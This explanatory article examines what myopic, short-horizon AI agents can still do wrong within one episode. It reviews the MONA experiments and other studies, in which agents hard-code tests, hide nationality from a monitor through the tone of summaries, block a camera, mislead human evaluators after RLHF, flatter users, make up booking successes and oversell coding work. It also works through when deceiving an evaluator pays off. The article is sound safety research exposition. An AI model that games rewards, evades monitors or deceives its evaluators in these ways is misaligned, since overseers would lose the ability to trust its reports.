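# Harms a myopic AI agent can still cause within a single episode

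## What a short horizon prevents and what it leaves open

A myopic AI agent gives no weight to anything beyond a short, fixed horizon, which may be a single action or a single task. AI safety researchers are interested in such agents because several of the outcomes they fear most require an AI to pursue long-term goals. For example, an AI might behave well for months so that people trust it with more, or gather money and access now to use much later. A myopic agent has no reason to do either. It may still have reason to do other harmful things, and which ones depends on exactly what its horizon excludes.

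### Episodes, rewards and returns

Terms such as "episode" come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. In a typical formal definition, such as the one in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an episode runs from a starting state to a last step T, and its return is the plain sum of the rewards along the way. A natural episode would be one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. The actions in an episode all count towards the same return, and nothing that happens afterwards can change it.

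Developers can easily be wrong about whether the total stays fixed. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model that cares about the reward recorded for its work in a database and wants nobody ever to edit the number. Such a model has a reason to hold on to power for as long as the database exists, however short its episodes look. Developers who revise the rewards of old episodes may unintentionally teach a model this kind of concern.

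Many versions of the theory count later rewards for less than earlier ones. The return from step t onward is then

G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + ...

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. With γ at 1, delay costs nothing.

When the discount factor γ is 0, every term after the first disappears, so the agent optimizes only for the feedback on its current action. This is single-step myopia, and *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, trains agents on this objective. In that paper, a step lasts until the next reward or until the environment returns something the agent could react to, so writing a whole computer program in one go may count as one step. An agent with single-step myopia can still take on tasks that need many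 steps, because a person can score each action by how promising it looks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Leike and colleagues, points out that a user could teach an agent to do a backflip this way without being able to do one.

Single-episode myopia is a weaker condition. The agent cares about all the reward in the current episode and nothing after it, like the boxed myopic agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. The discount factor can equal 1 right up to the last step because the end of the episode sets the horizon, so the agent may plan far ahead if the episode is long. A related design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) acts indefinitely but always plans N steps ahead, so its horizon moves forward with each step.

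### What the horizon buys

Suppose an agent can give up 1 point of reward now to gain 100 points in a later episode, 100 steps away. A far-sighted agent with γ = 0.99 values the plan at about 36.6 − 1 = 35.6 and goes ahead. An agent with single-episode myopia gives rewards in later episodes zero weight, so it values the plan at −1 and refuses. It would still refuse if the later gain were a million points.

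The two kinds of myopia lead to different choices when the delayed part falls inside the episode. In the table, we assume that each agent's only alternative is to do nothing, for a reward of 0, and that the far-sighted agent discounts future rewards only slightly.

| The act | Far-sighted agent | Single-episode myopia | Single-step myopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 now, gain 100 in a later episode | does it | refuses | refuses |
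| Lose 1 now, gain 100 later in this episode | does it | does it | refuses |
| Gain 1 now, lose 100 later in this episode | refuses | refuses | does it |
| Gain 1 now, lose 100 in a later episode | refuses | does it | does it |

A short horizon can remove the motive for patient deception. Carlsmith calls an AI a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, and contrasts it with a reward-seeker, which wants only a high reward on the current episode. If no AI could seize power, or the process that hands out its rewards, for at least six months, a reward-seeker with shorter episodes would have no motive to work towards either. If it learned that other AIs were preparing a takeover, it would have a motive to tell people, provided that doing so earned it reward.

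The same reasoning applies to less visible preparation. A schemer employed as a programmer might plant a security hole for a later escape, or deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities so that its developers underestimate it. Both usually reduce its immediate reward. Carlsmith's example is a request to hack a certain computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. Anyone can check whether the banana appeared, so the developers can give full reward for success, and a reward-seeker that held back would lose that reward. A short horizon therefore improves safety, and improves it a lot if most dangerous plans are long.

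A strictly myopic agent may sometimes act as though it were patient, depending on its decision theory. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay from an online forum, describes a button that gives an agent +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. A far-sighted agent would not press it, but a myopic one should. Suppose, however, that the myopic agent knows the agent in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too, and its own total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its total is 0, so it has reason to refrain even though it doesn't care about the future. (An agent that considered only what its own choice causes would still press.) Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. If the −10 falls on every step after the thousandth, and the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that point, it expects to lose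 more than it gains by pressing.

### What the horizon leaves open

The button example also shows a kind of harm that myopia doesn't prevent. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats refraining from pressing as a stand-in for deception, because both give up reward now for more reward later, and its stated aim is an agent that reliably presses. But if the −10 stands for damage to somebody, pressing is the harmful act, and the myopic agent does it. The agent's indifference to what happens after its horizon makes it refuse long-term schemes, but also makes it accept damage that arrives later, as in the bottom row of the table.

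A better reward function would not prevent damage that occurs beyond the agent's planning horizon. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* counts as an advantage of short planning that mistakes about far-future events in the reward function have no immediate implications for safety. But correct provisions for such events have no effect either. Designers could add an enormous penalty for poisoning a river in twenty years' time, and an agent that plans N steps ahead would ignore it if the poisoning lay beyond step N. Someone else has to watch for the later harm. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* acknowledges that training a single-step agent leaves the user responsible for avoiding bad long-term consequences.

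A myopic AI still has its full motive for any act that benefits it within the horizon. Carlsmith stresses that an AI concerned only with the current episode can still pretend to be better behaved than it is, for instance when people would otherwise shut it down halfway through. It can also try to take control of its own reward if it can do so before the episode ends. He adds that myopia is less reassuring when episodes are longer, and developers who want AIs to carry out long tasks may well train them on long episodes.

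Myopia leaves open any harmful act that would still be the agent's best choice if nothing after the episode mattered, and prevents the others. (For an agent with single-step myopia, the same test applies to the step instead of the episode.) Consider a programming agent whose reward depends on passing a set of tests. Myopia prevents it from hiding a security hole for use next year, because the agent gains nothing from that effort in the current episode. The agent may still write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, since this could earn the reward within the episode.

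Cheating can be profitable without being the agent's best choice. If honest code would earn the same reward for less effort, the agent has no motive to cheat, and myopia does not give it one. Myopia does change what can deter the agent. The prospect of an inspection next month can deter a far-sighted agent, but a myopic agent is deterred only if the inspection's result would affect its reward before the episode ends.

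### Short episodes and short-sighted agents

Training with short episodes need not produce a myopic agent. One reason is that developers may be wrong about where the episode ends. Carlsmith distinguishes the period that people call an episode from the period over which training actually pushes the model to optimise. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how the two can differ. Their toy agents played a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves, in which cooperating loses half a point immediately but adds a full point in the next round. With the discount factor γ set to 0, so that future rewards don't count, a myopic learner should always defect. Agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method, which shifts the policy towards actions that earned more, almost always defected.

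Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, was less dependable. In three runs out of five, the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time because it confused the effect of its current move with that of its previous one. It mostly repeated its last move, so it mostly tried cooperation just after cooperating, when rewards were good, and defection just after defecting, when they were poor. Krueger and colleagues also added an outer loop that periodically replaced the weakest learners in a population with copies of the strongest. In large populations, this often produced cooperation too, although each learner's objective stayed fully myopic.

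Even if developers set the boundary correctly, a model can learn an aim that reaches past it. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute windows might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, since that aim can score just as well in ten minutes. *Non-myopia Stories* (2023) reports that many people expect myopia by default, because training gives a model no reason to care about what happens after it has been rewarded. It lists a built-in tendency of learning towards long-term goals among the likelier ways for this expectation to fail. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method removes an incentive, but they do not claim that it guarantees a policy without longer plans.

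Suppose the training has nonetheless worked, and the agent gives no weight to anything after its episode. This is the most favorable assumption for short horizons as a safety measure, and any harm the agent could still cause under it can be explained without a hidden long-term goal.

Nearly all the evidence about such harms comes from ordinary trained models, and nobody has shown that most of these are myopic. When one of them deceives an evaluator and scores higher for it in the same episode, this shows that the model could deceive and that doing so raised its score within the episode, but not why it did so or whether a strictly myopic agent would have done the same. The evidence is strongest when a harmful habit grows during reinforcement learning on self-contained episodes. Training updates there depend only on reward within the episode, so the habit very probably spread because it increased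 that reward, whatever the model's aims. The evidence is much weaker when researchers instruct a model to pursue a distant goal at any cost and then catch it lying, because the goal may fully explain the lie.

Good behaviour in an ordinary model is also hard to interpret. One way to investigate a model's motives, which Carlsmith calls an honest test, is to put it in an episode where bad behaviour really will earn reward and tell it so. A reward-seeker should misbehave, but a schemer might not, because its chances of gaining much more power later depend on looking trustworthy now. A low rate of misconduct among models that may have goals beyond the episode can therefore understate how often a myopic agent would misbehave given the same opportunity.

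## What training on one step at a time removes: the MONA experiments

The most controlled evidence on what a short horizon prevents comes from experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. In each of three settings, they trained the same kind of agent twice, with the same feedback on every step, and changed only how far ahead the training counted rewards. They call the short-sighted method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA.

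### The training target

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent so that each action maximises the expected return up to the end of the episode. MONA replaces that sum with

r_t + A_t

where r_t is the immediate reward for the action and A_t is the approval feedback, an evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. No reward from a later step enters the formula. Any foresight comes from the evaluator, so the training only encourages plans whose point the evaluator can see.

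The evaluator has to score the action without seeing its outcome. It can spend weeks researching the likely consequences or ask the agent to explain its choice, but it can't carry out the action and score the result, because that would bring the later reward back into the formula.

Farquhar and colleagues use this target to divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes one undesired action and gets a high reward for it. In multi-step reward hacking, it follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high return.

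Suppose that during training an agent happens to take a harmless-looking action on step one that enables an exploit with a large reward on step two. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes both actions more likely, because the return from each includes that reward. Under MONA, the developers split the episode into single steps before they update the model. The exploit still gets credit for its reward, but the first action gets credit only for its own immediate reward and approval. If the evaluator judges the first action slightly less useful than the alternatives, even without knowing that the exploit exists, the agent will take it less often and the exploit will lose the set-up it depends on.

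### Writing tests, then code

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, received short Python problems. On step one it wrote ten tests for the problem, and on step two it wrote a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. The researchers measured the real quality of the programs with a separate set of good tests, which played no part in training. (They also told the model that it was a "bad programmer", because it could already solve such problems and would otherwise have had little to learn.)

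With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's return rose, but its programs did badly on the separate tests. After about 500 rounds of training, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, all ten tests used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the agent's program just returned the list it was given. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less of the training reward but did better on the separate tests.

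Under these reward weights, a small advantage is enough to make the exploit worthwhile. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program, and each character of code subtracts 0.002 from the reward. Suppose the rater gives a varied set of tests 1.0 and the repeated test 0.9. These two ratings are invented, but the weights are real. The program that returns its input is eight characters shorter than the one that sorts it, so the two strategies compare as follows.

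| | Varied tests, real sorting | Repeated test, input returned |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: score for the tests | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Step 2: share of tests passed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Step 2: cost of the extra characters | −0.016 | 0 |
| Total | 1.084 | 1.090 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the exploit by 0.006. The margin would be larger on a harder problem, where an honest program might fail some of the varied tests. On step one, MONA compares only 0.100 with 0.090, so it favours the varied tests. A program that returns its input unchanged fails most of those tests, so the agent then does best by sorting.

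The result in this example also depends heavily on the rater. If it had given both sets of tests 1.0, MONA training would not have favoured either. The podcast host Daniel Filan raised this problem in a 2025 interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper. Lindner replied that the training would then put no pressure on the agent to write easy tests, and its choice would depend on the model's existing habits. He suspected that the rater scored thorough tests slightly higher even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, but the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thinks the bias is realistic, since a human reviewer would also find ten copies of one test odd. That seems plausible for an exploit this crude. A preparation that looked exactly as good as honest work would be a harder case, since MONA removes the incentive for it without adding a penalty.

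MONA does not remove a one-step exploit in the same task. On step two the agent can see the tests, so it can write a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer. This needs no preparation and the agent gets the whole reward immediately, so MONA reinforces it just as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Farquhar and colleagues saw their agents do this in some cases. Hard-coding was not the best strategy under their final reward, but only because that reward penalized long code. Ten special cases of about 30 characters each would reduce the reward by 0.6, while a program that sorts the list would reduce it by less than 0.1. Without the penalty, hard-coding would earn as much reward as an honest solution, and more on any problem the agent couldn't fully solve.

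### Hiding information in loan applications

In the second experiment, the agent learned to hide information from a monitor. The researchers generated loan applications in which the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but they wanted an agent that ignored nationality. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarised the application, and a frozen copy of the model penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The agent then decided from the summary alone, earning +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The best rule that ignores nationality is to check whether income exceeds expenses, which gives the right answer 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

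The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Their performance collapsed when the researchers swapped only the nationality on an application, so their decisions did depend on it. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of their summaries. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh, but warned of very little disposable income when she was English. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationality did not affect their performance.

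An accident in the experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the agents to hide what they were doing. In one run, the researchers got a sign wrong and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still kept nationality out of the summary and encoded it in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so encoding it in the tone was the first way the agent found to use it.

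The researchers also tested whether the exploit took two steps by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well with them as the agent did, so a slanted summary was enough to sway even an untrained reader. Later the agent did better than the copy because it had learned to read the code it used in its summaries. MONA prevented both versions of the exploit. It seems to work because the reward for slanting the summary comes on a later step, whether or not that step requires any special skill.

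Lindner was less sure that the result would hold under stronger training. The secret is a single bit, Welsh or English, and a summary might carry traces of it by accident. MONA gives the agent no reason to deliberately leave such traces in step one, but it rewards the agent for using them in step two.

### Blocking the camera

The third experiment uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The researchers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent earns 1 point for every box it puts in the hole and loses 0.01 per move. If it first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can put both in the hole. Even if this takes 15 extra moves, the agent gains 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 points.

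To set the approval scores, the researchers computed the best policy for doing the task as intended, then scored each move by how well an agent following that policy would do from there. Blocking the camera doesn't help an agent that will push in only one box, so the move earns no extra approval and the MONA agent doesn't learn it.

The grid world is simple enough for the researchers to try every horizon from a single move to the full 50. As the horizon grew, agents began to block the camera, first from the positions where the exploit needed the fewest moves. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed the task. But agents with horizons of roughly five to fifteen moves, by Lindner's estimate, still did the task properly and left the camera alone. In a variant where it took several boxes to block the view, longer horizons were also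 safe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that developers won't know how many steps an exploit takes, so they will have to guess low.

They also trained neural networks on this task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. For MONA the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. These percentages come from data that the original team released, so they confirm its analysis but don't amount to a second training run. (Heath did rerun the simpler version without neural networks.)

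One objection is that the MONA agents may never have found the exploit. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This is fairly strong evidence that MONA prevents the exploit by changing the agent's incentives, at least when the approval favours the intended behaviour as clearly as it does here.

### When the approval contains the outcome

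The protection disappears if the approval includes the later reward. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan applications. Instead of using the monitor's score, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it went back to slanting its summaries because a slanted summary now earned a better score immediately.

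An evaluator who only imagines the outcome can make a similar mistake. Filan raised an objection, which he attributes to the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI is writing a book. A reader who has seen the first paragraph imagines the finished work and approves because it will sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Filan suggested that the danger lies with evaluators who know a middling amount, enough to foresee a good result but not the bad means of reaching it. Evaluators who can't foresee the result give the preparation no credit, and those who foresee both the result and the means disapprove.

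Lindner accepted that such cases are possible but thought them unlikely with a human evaluator, because someone who can predict that an action will lead to a high reward will usually also see how. He was more worried about prediction markets, where traders bet on what will happen. Some traders might notice that a summary gives away the applicant's nationality and bet on a high reward. They would have no reason to tell anyone, so the evaluator would approve the exploit without understanding it. I think this is the main crux for MONA, because the more an evaluator relies on forecasts of measured success, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

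Heath tried approval scores that a program had learned from examples, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour and to the exploit, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval score. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. These results are very weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

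Even good approval doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid an exploit, since the exploit's first move may happen to look best to the evaluator. Longer horizons aren't reliably better or worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to realistic agents. Lindner said that the team had hoped for a more realistic demonstration but had not managed one, partly because training language models over many steps was still difficult when the project began. Another experiment, with two agents bidding against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because even ordinary reinforcement learning never produced stable collusion for MONA to prevent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of language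 models in small safety-themed grid worlds, found that reinforcement learning reliably raised the visible reward without improving a hidden measure of safety. It warns that standard changes to how training assigns credit may not solve the problem alone. MONA is a more drastic change, but it also leaves the flawed reward unchanged.

### What fits inside one step

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not address single-step reward hacking. They prove that, in their model of the incentives, an agent trained this way has no reason to influence later states or rewards, but still has reason to influence its immediate reward and the approval it receives. That includes making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well when it won't. Their standard example is sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Lindner remarked that the usual way of training chatbots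 on human ratings is "kind of MONA already", because it typically optimises one response at a time, so the flattery it produces is a fair example of what one-step incentives can do.

The MONA paper still considers it progress if only single-step hacks remain. An agent has fewer ways to undermine an evaluation in one action than in ten, and it can't first lead the evaluator into an unfamiliar situation. A single action also tends to affect the world less, so the paper expects most single-step hacks to produce useless behaviour that poses little danger. These arguments assume that each step is small.

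Whether an exploit takes one step or several depends on how the developers divide the task into steps. If the programming agent wrote its tests and its program in a single reply and received one score for both, repeating an easy test and writing a trivial program would be a single action. That action would score 1.090, compared with 1.084 for honest work, so MONA would reinforce the exploit that it removed when the tests and the program were separate steps.

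If every line of the program were its own step, most of the incentive for hard-coding would also disappear, because only the last line would receive the reward for passing the tests, and an evaluator could mark down a line that singles out one input. But the evaluator would have to judge code one line at a time. If each step were a single token (a word or part of a word), there would often be nothing to judge. At the other extreme, an agent that writes a long report as one step can choose misleading evidence in the first chapter to support a false conclusion in the last, and training will reward both choices.

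Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour rather than waiting a day for the final result. With shorter steps, the agent depends more on what the evaluator can foresee and is less able to find better strategies of its own. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so an agent that needed their approval for each move would probably never have learned it.

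Very short steps also have practical problems. When a reader asked how MONA would work for an agent that uses a computer, with a judge scoring every click, Farquhar and colleagues recommended steps of perhaps 100 such actions instead. They also suggested showing the judge the immediate result of each step so it could catch simple errors. This relaxes the rule against looking at consequences, but only by one step.

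The right step length also depends on how capable the agent is. A weak agent may be unable to do serious harm even in a long step, but a more capable one can plan more and do more damage in the same step. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the safe step for strongly superhuman systems may be very short, but they don't know how short.

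## Winning approval by deceiving the evaluator

However short the steps are, an agent can mislead its evaluator in a single message and be rewarded for it immediately. An agent that maximises approval picks the output with the highest expected approval. The evaluator bases its approval on what it believes about the work, and much of that belief comes from the output. For example, a research agent describes the experiment it ran, and a travel chatbot tells the customer whether the booking went through. The agent can therefore gain approval by doing better work or by making the same work look better.

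In symbols, the agent chooses the output x that maximises

E[A(b(x))]

where b(x) is what the evaluator believes after seeing x, A is the approval it gives when it holds that belief, and E stands for the expected value. The real quality of the work does not appear in the formula. It affects approval only as far as the evaluator can detect it, for example by running the code or looking up a source. Later rewards don't appear either, so an agent with single-step myopia has this motive in full.

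### When a misleading report pays

Suppose an agent's experiment gave weak results. An honest report earns 0.6. A misleading report earns 0.9 if the evaluator believes it and 0 if the evaluator catches it. If the chance of catching it is p, the misleading report pays when

0.9(1 − p) > 0.6, that is, when p < 1/3.

The agent misleads the evaluator at p = 0.2, because it expects 0.72 from doing so, but reports honestly at p = 0.5, where it would expect only 0.45 from misleading.

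Only detection within the episode counts towards p. If the evaluator catches one misleading report in five before giving a score, p is 0.2 and the myopic agent misleads, even if an audit next month exposes all the others. The audit can only help people repair the damage or train a better successor. Developers could withhold the score until the auditors finish, which would make the audit part of the episode. MONA allows this as long as the auditors check the report and don't try out the plan it recommends.

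The threshold also depends on the score for an honest report. If an honest report scores h and a successful misleading one scores m, misleading has the higher expected score when p < 1 − h/m. On a harder task, where honest work scores only 0.3, the threshold rises from one third to two thirds. On an easy task, where honest work scores 0.85, it falls to about 6%. The incentive to mislead is therefore greatest when the agent can't do what people asked. Punishing deception more heavily lowers the threshold. If a report that the evaluator catches scores −0.9 instead of 0, the threshold falls from one third to one sixth.

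An agent can learn to deceive its evaluators without planning to. During training, some outputs will happen to describe the work too favourably. If evaluators approve of those outputs more, training makes similar ones more likely.

### What models learn from human ratings

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared each of two small language models before and after this kind of training, on tasks that took a single reply.

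In the first task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, who could read the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements. The students typically wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated this in training by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

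| Task and source of the training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed, but evaluators caught fewer of their wrong answers. The share caught fell from 59% before the training to 35% after it on the first reading task, and from 70% to 52% for programs. In terms of the worked example, the models had learned to lower p.

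The models misled their evaluators in several ways. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence, such as made-up statistics, was more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students relied on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, yet it passed every test the reviewer wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds on average against 540, so they had not become lazier.

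Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding them for being correct instead of for winning imitated human approval. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This is good evidence that flaws in the approval signal caused the deception. But the models were small by current standards, and the researchers didn't test evaluators with more time or expertise.

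An agent that can tell evaluators apart can also treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in conversations of one or two turns. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed with an error that users couldn't see, and users gave poor ratings to bad news. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them, although the original model had safety training and rarely did so.

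The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and encouraged only them. An example with invented ratings shows why. Suppose most users rate sound advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.1, while the susceptible 2% rate sound advice 0.2 and encouragement 0.9. The average rating is then 0.788 if everyone gets sound advice, 0.116 if everyone gets encouragement, and 0.802 if only the susceptible users get encouragement and the rest get sound advice. Targeting therefore raises the average by 0.014 over giving everyone sound advice, a gain that would be easy to overlook in the overall ratings. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the targeting model from the original.

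Language models played all the users in this experiment, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. It also shows that the deception needs hardly any foresight. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour, although they attribute this to unstable training.

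### Flattery and false success in use

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, adjusted the model's instructions two days later, and began restoring the old version on 28 April.

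OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release. Its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the trial. Users' approval therefore misled OpenAI twice, first as a training signal and then as evidence that the training had worked. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a later explanation, which it called an early assessment, it suggested that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The user ratings may therefore be only part of the cause.

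Coding agents can win approval by overstating what they have finished. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) used an AI judge to examine about 8,600 real coding sessions for "overselling", where an agent leads the user to believe that work is more complete or better verified than the agent's own logs support. Severe overselling, which was either flagrant or had serious consequences, occurred in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of sessions from Transluce's own staff and systems.

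In one of the severe cases, an agent had to interview a user about a product's design and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer for each, saved these answers as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

These sessions show that overselling happens in ordinary work, but they don't show why. Transluce's definition includes careless claims, and a deployed agent may not receive any reward for satisfying the user. The large difference between the two samples also suggests that neither rate would hold for other users and tasks.

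*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a more direct test of motive. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, fine-tuned OpenAI's model o3 on claims about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then observed what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its original training progressed. A reward-seeker would behave this way, but the result doesn't show how far ahead o3 looks.

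A capable model may also be very good at changing an evaluator's mind. In experiments with 6,923 people, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The models shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models still led by about four points after the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them. In a separate experiment, an AI or a professional fundraiser asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

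The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only matched the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

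These people were not grading the AI, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade them, so the experiments measure whether it can persuade people, not whether it would choose to. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. But an agent that seeks approval for its current answer only needs the evaluator to believe it until they score the answer. The median conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, much shorter than many episodes.

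### The dispute over training on approval

In 2020 the researchers Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger argued in writing about whether training an agent on one step at a time offers any protection against manipulation. Ngo thought it did not. Part of his case is mathematical. Let M(s,a) be the approval for taking action a in situation s, and suppose that the action leads to situation s′. Ngo defined a reward

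R = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

where the last term is the highest approval available for any action a′ in the next situation. A far-sighted agent that maximises this reward will choose the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises approval. For example, take γ = 1 and an action with approval 0.9, which leads to a situation where the best action has approval 0.8. The reward for the first action is 0.1. The rest of the episode is worth 0.8 to the far-sighted agent, so it values the action at 0.9, just as the myopic agent does. Every myopic training set-up therefore has a far-sighted equivalent, and Ngo concluded that the short horizon makes no inherent difference.

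The equivalence is correct, but it applies to a reward that developers would be unlikely to choose. They usually reward something easy to measure, such as passing tests. When Farquhar and colleagues used such rewards, the far-sighted agents learned exploits that the MONA agents did not. The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't influence the training process, as Ngo acknowledged. Another participant pointed out that even random behaviour is optimal for some reward function, and that this doesn't make random behaviour dangerous.

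Ngo's other argument concerns supervisors who have to predict what an agent will do next, and it is the source of the propaganda book example that Filan put to Lindner. In Ngo's version, the supervisor predicts the later paragraphs in enough detail to read the propaganda, is persuaded by it and rewards the paragraph that began the plan. A supervisor who predicts less detail might avoid this, but Ngo thought such a supervisor couldn't train a very capable agent. To approve the right bolt for a rocket, for instance, the supervisor would have to foresee months in advance how the bolt would fit.

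This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a supervisor can predict that a text will contain propaganda without imagining every sentence. Ngo anticipated this reply and answered that the supervisor would have to analyse the propaganda closely to know whether it helped make the book a bestseller. That may be true of a supervisor who approves anything that will sell, but one who disapproves of propaganda doesn't need to know how well it sells. Ngo is still right that myopic training does not prevent manipulation, because the reading model in the study by Wen and colleagues misled people with a single reply, without anyone having to imagine a later one.

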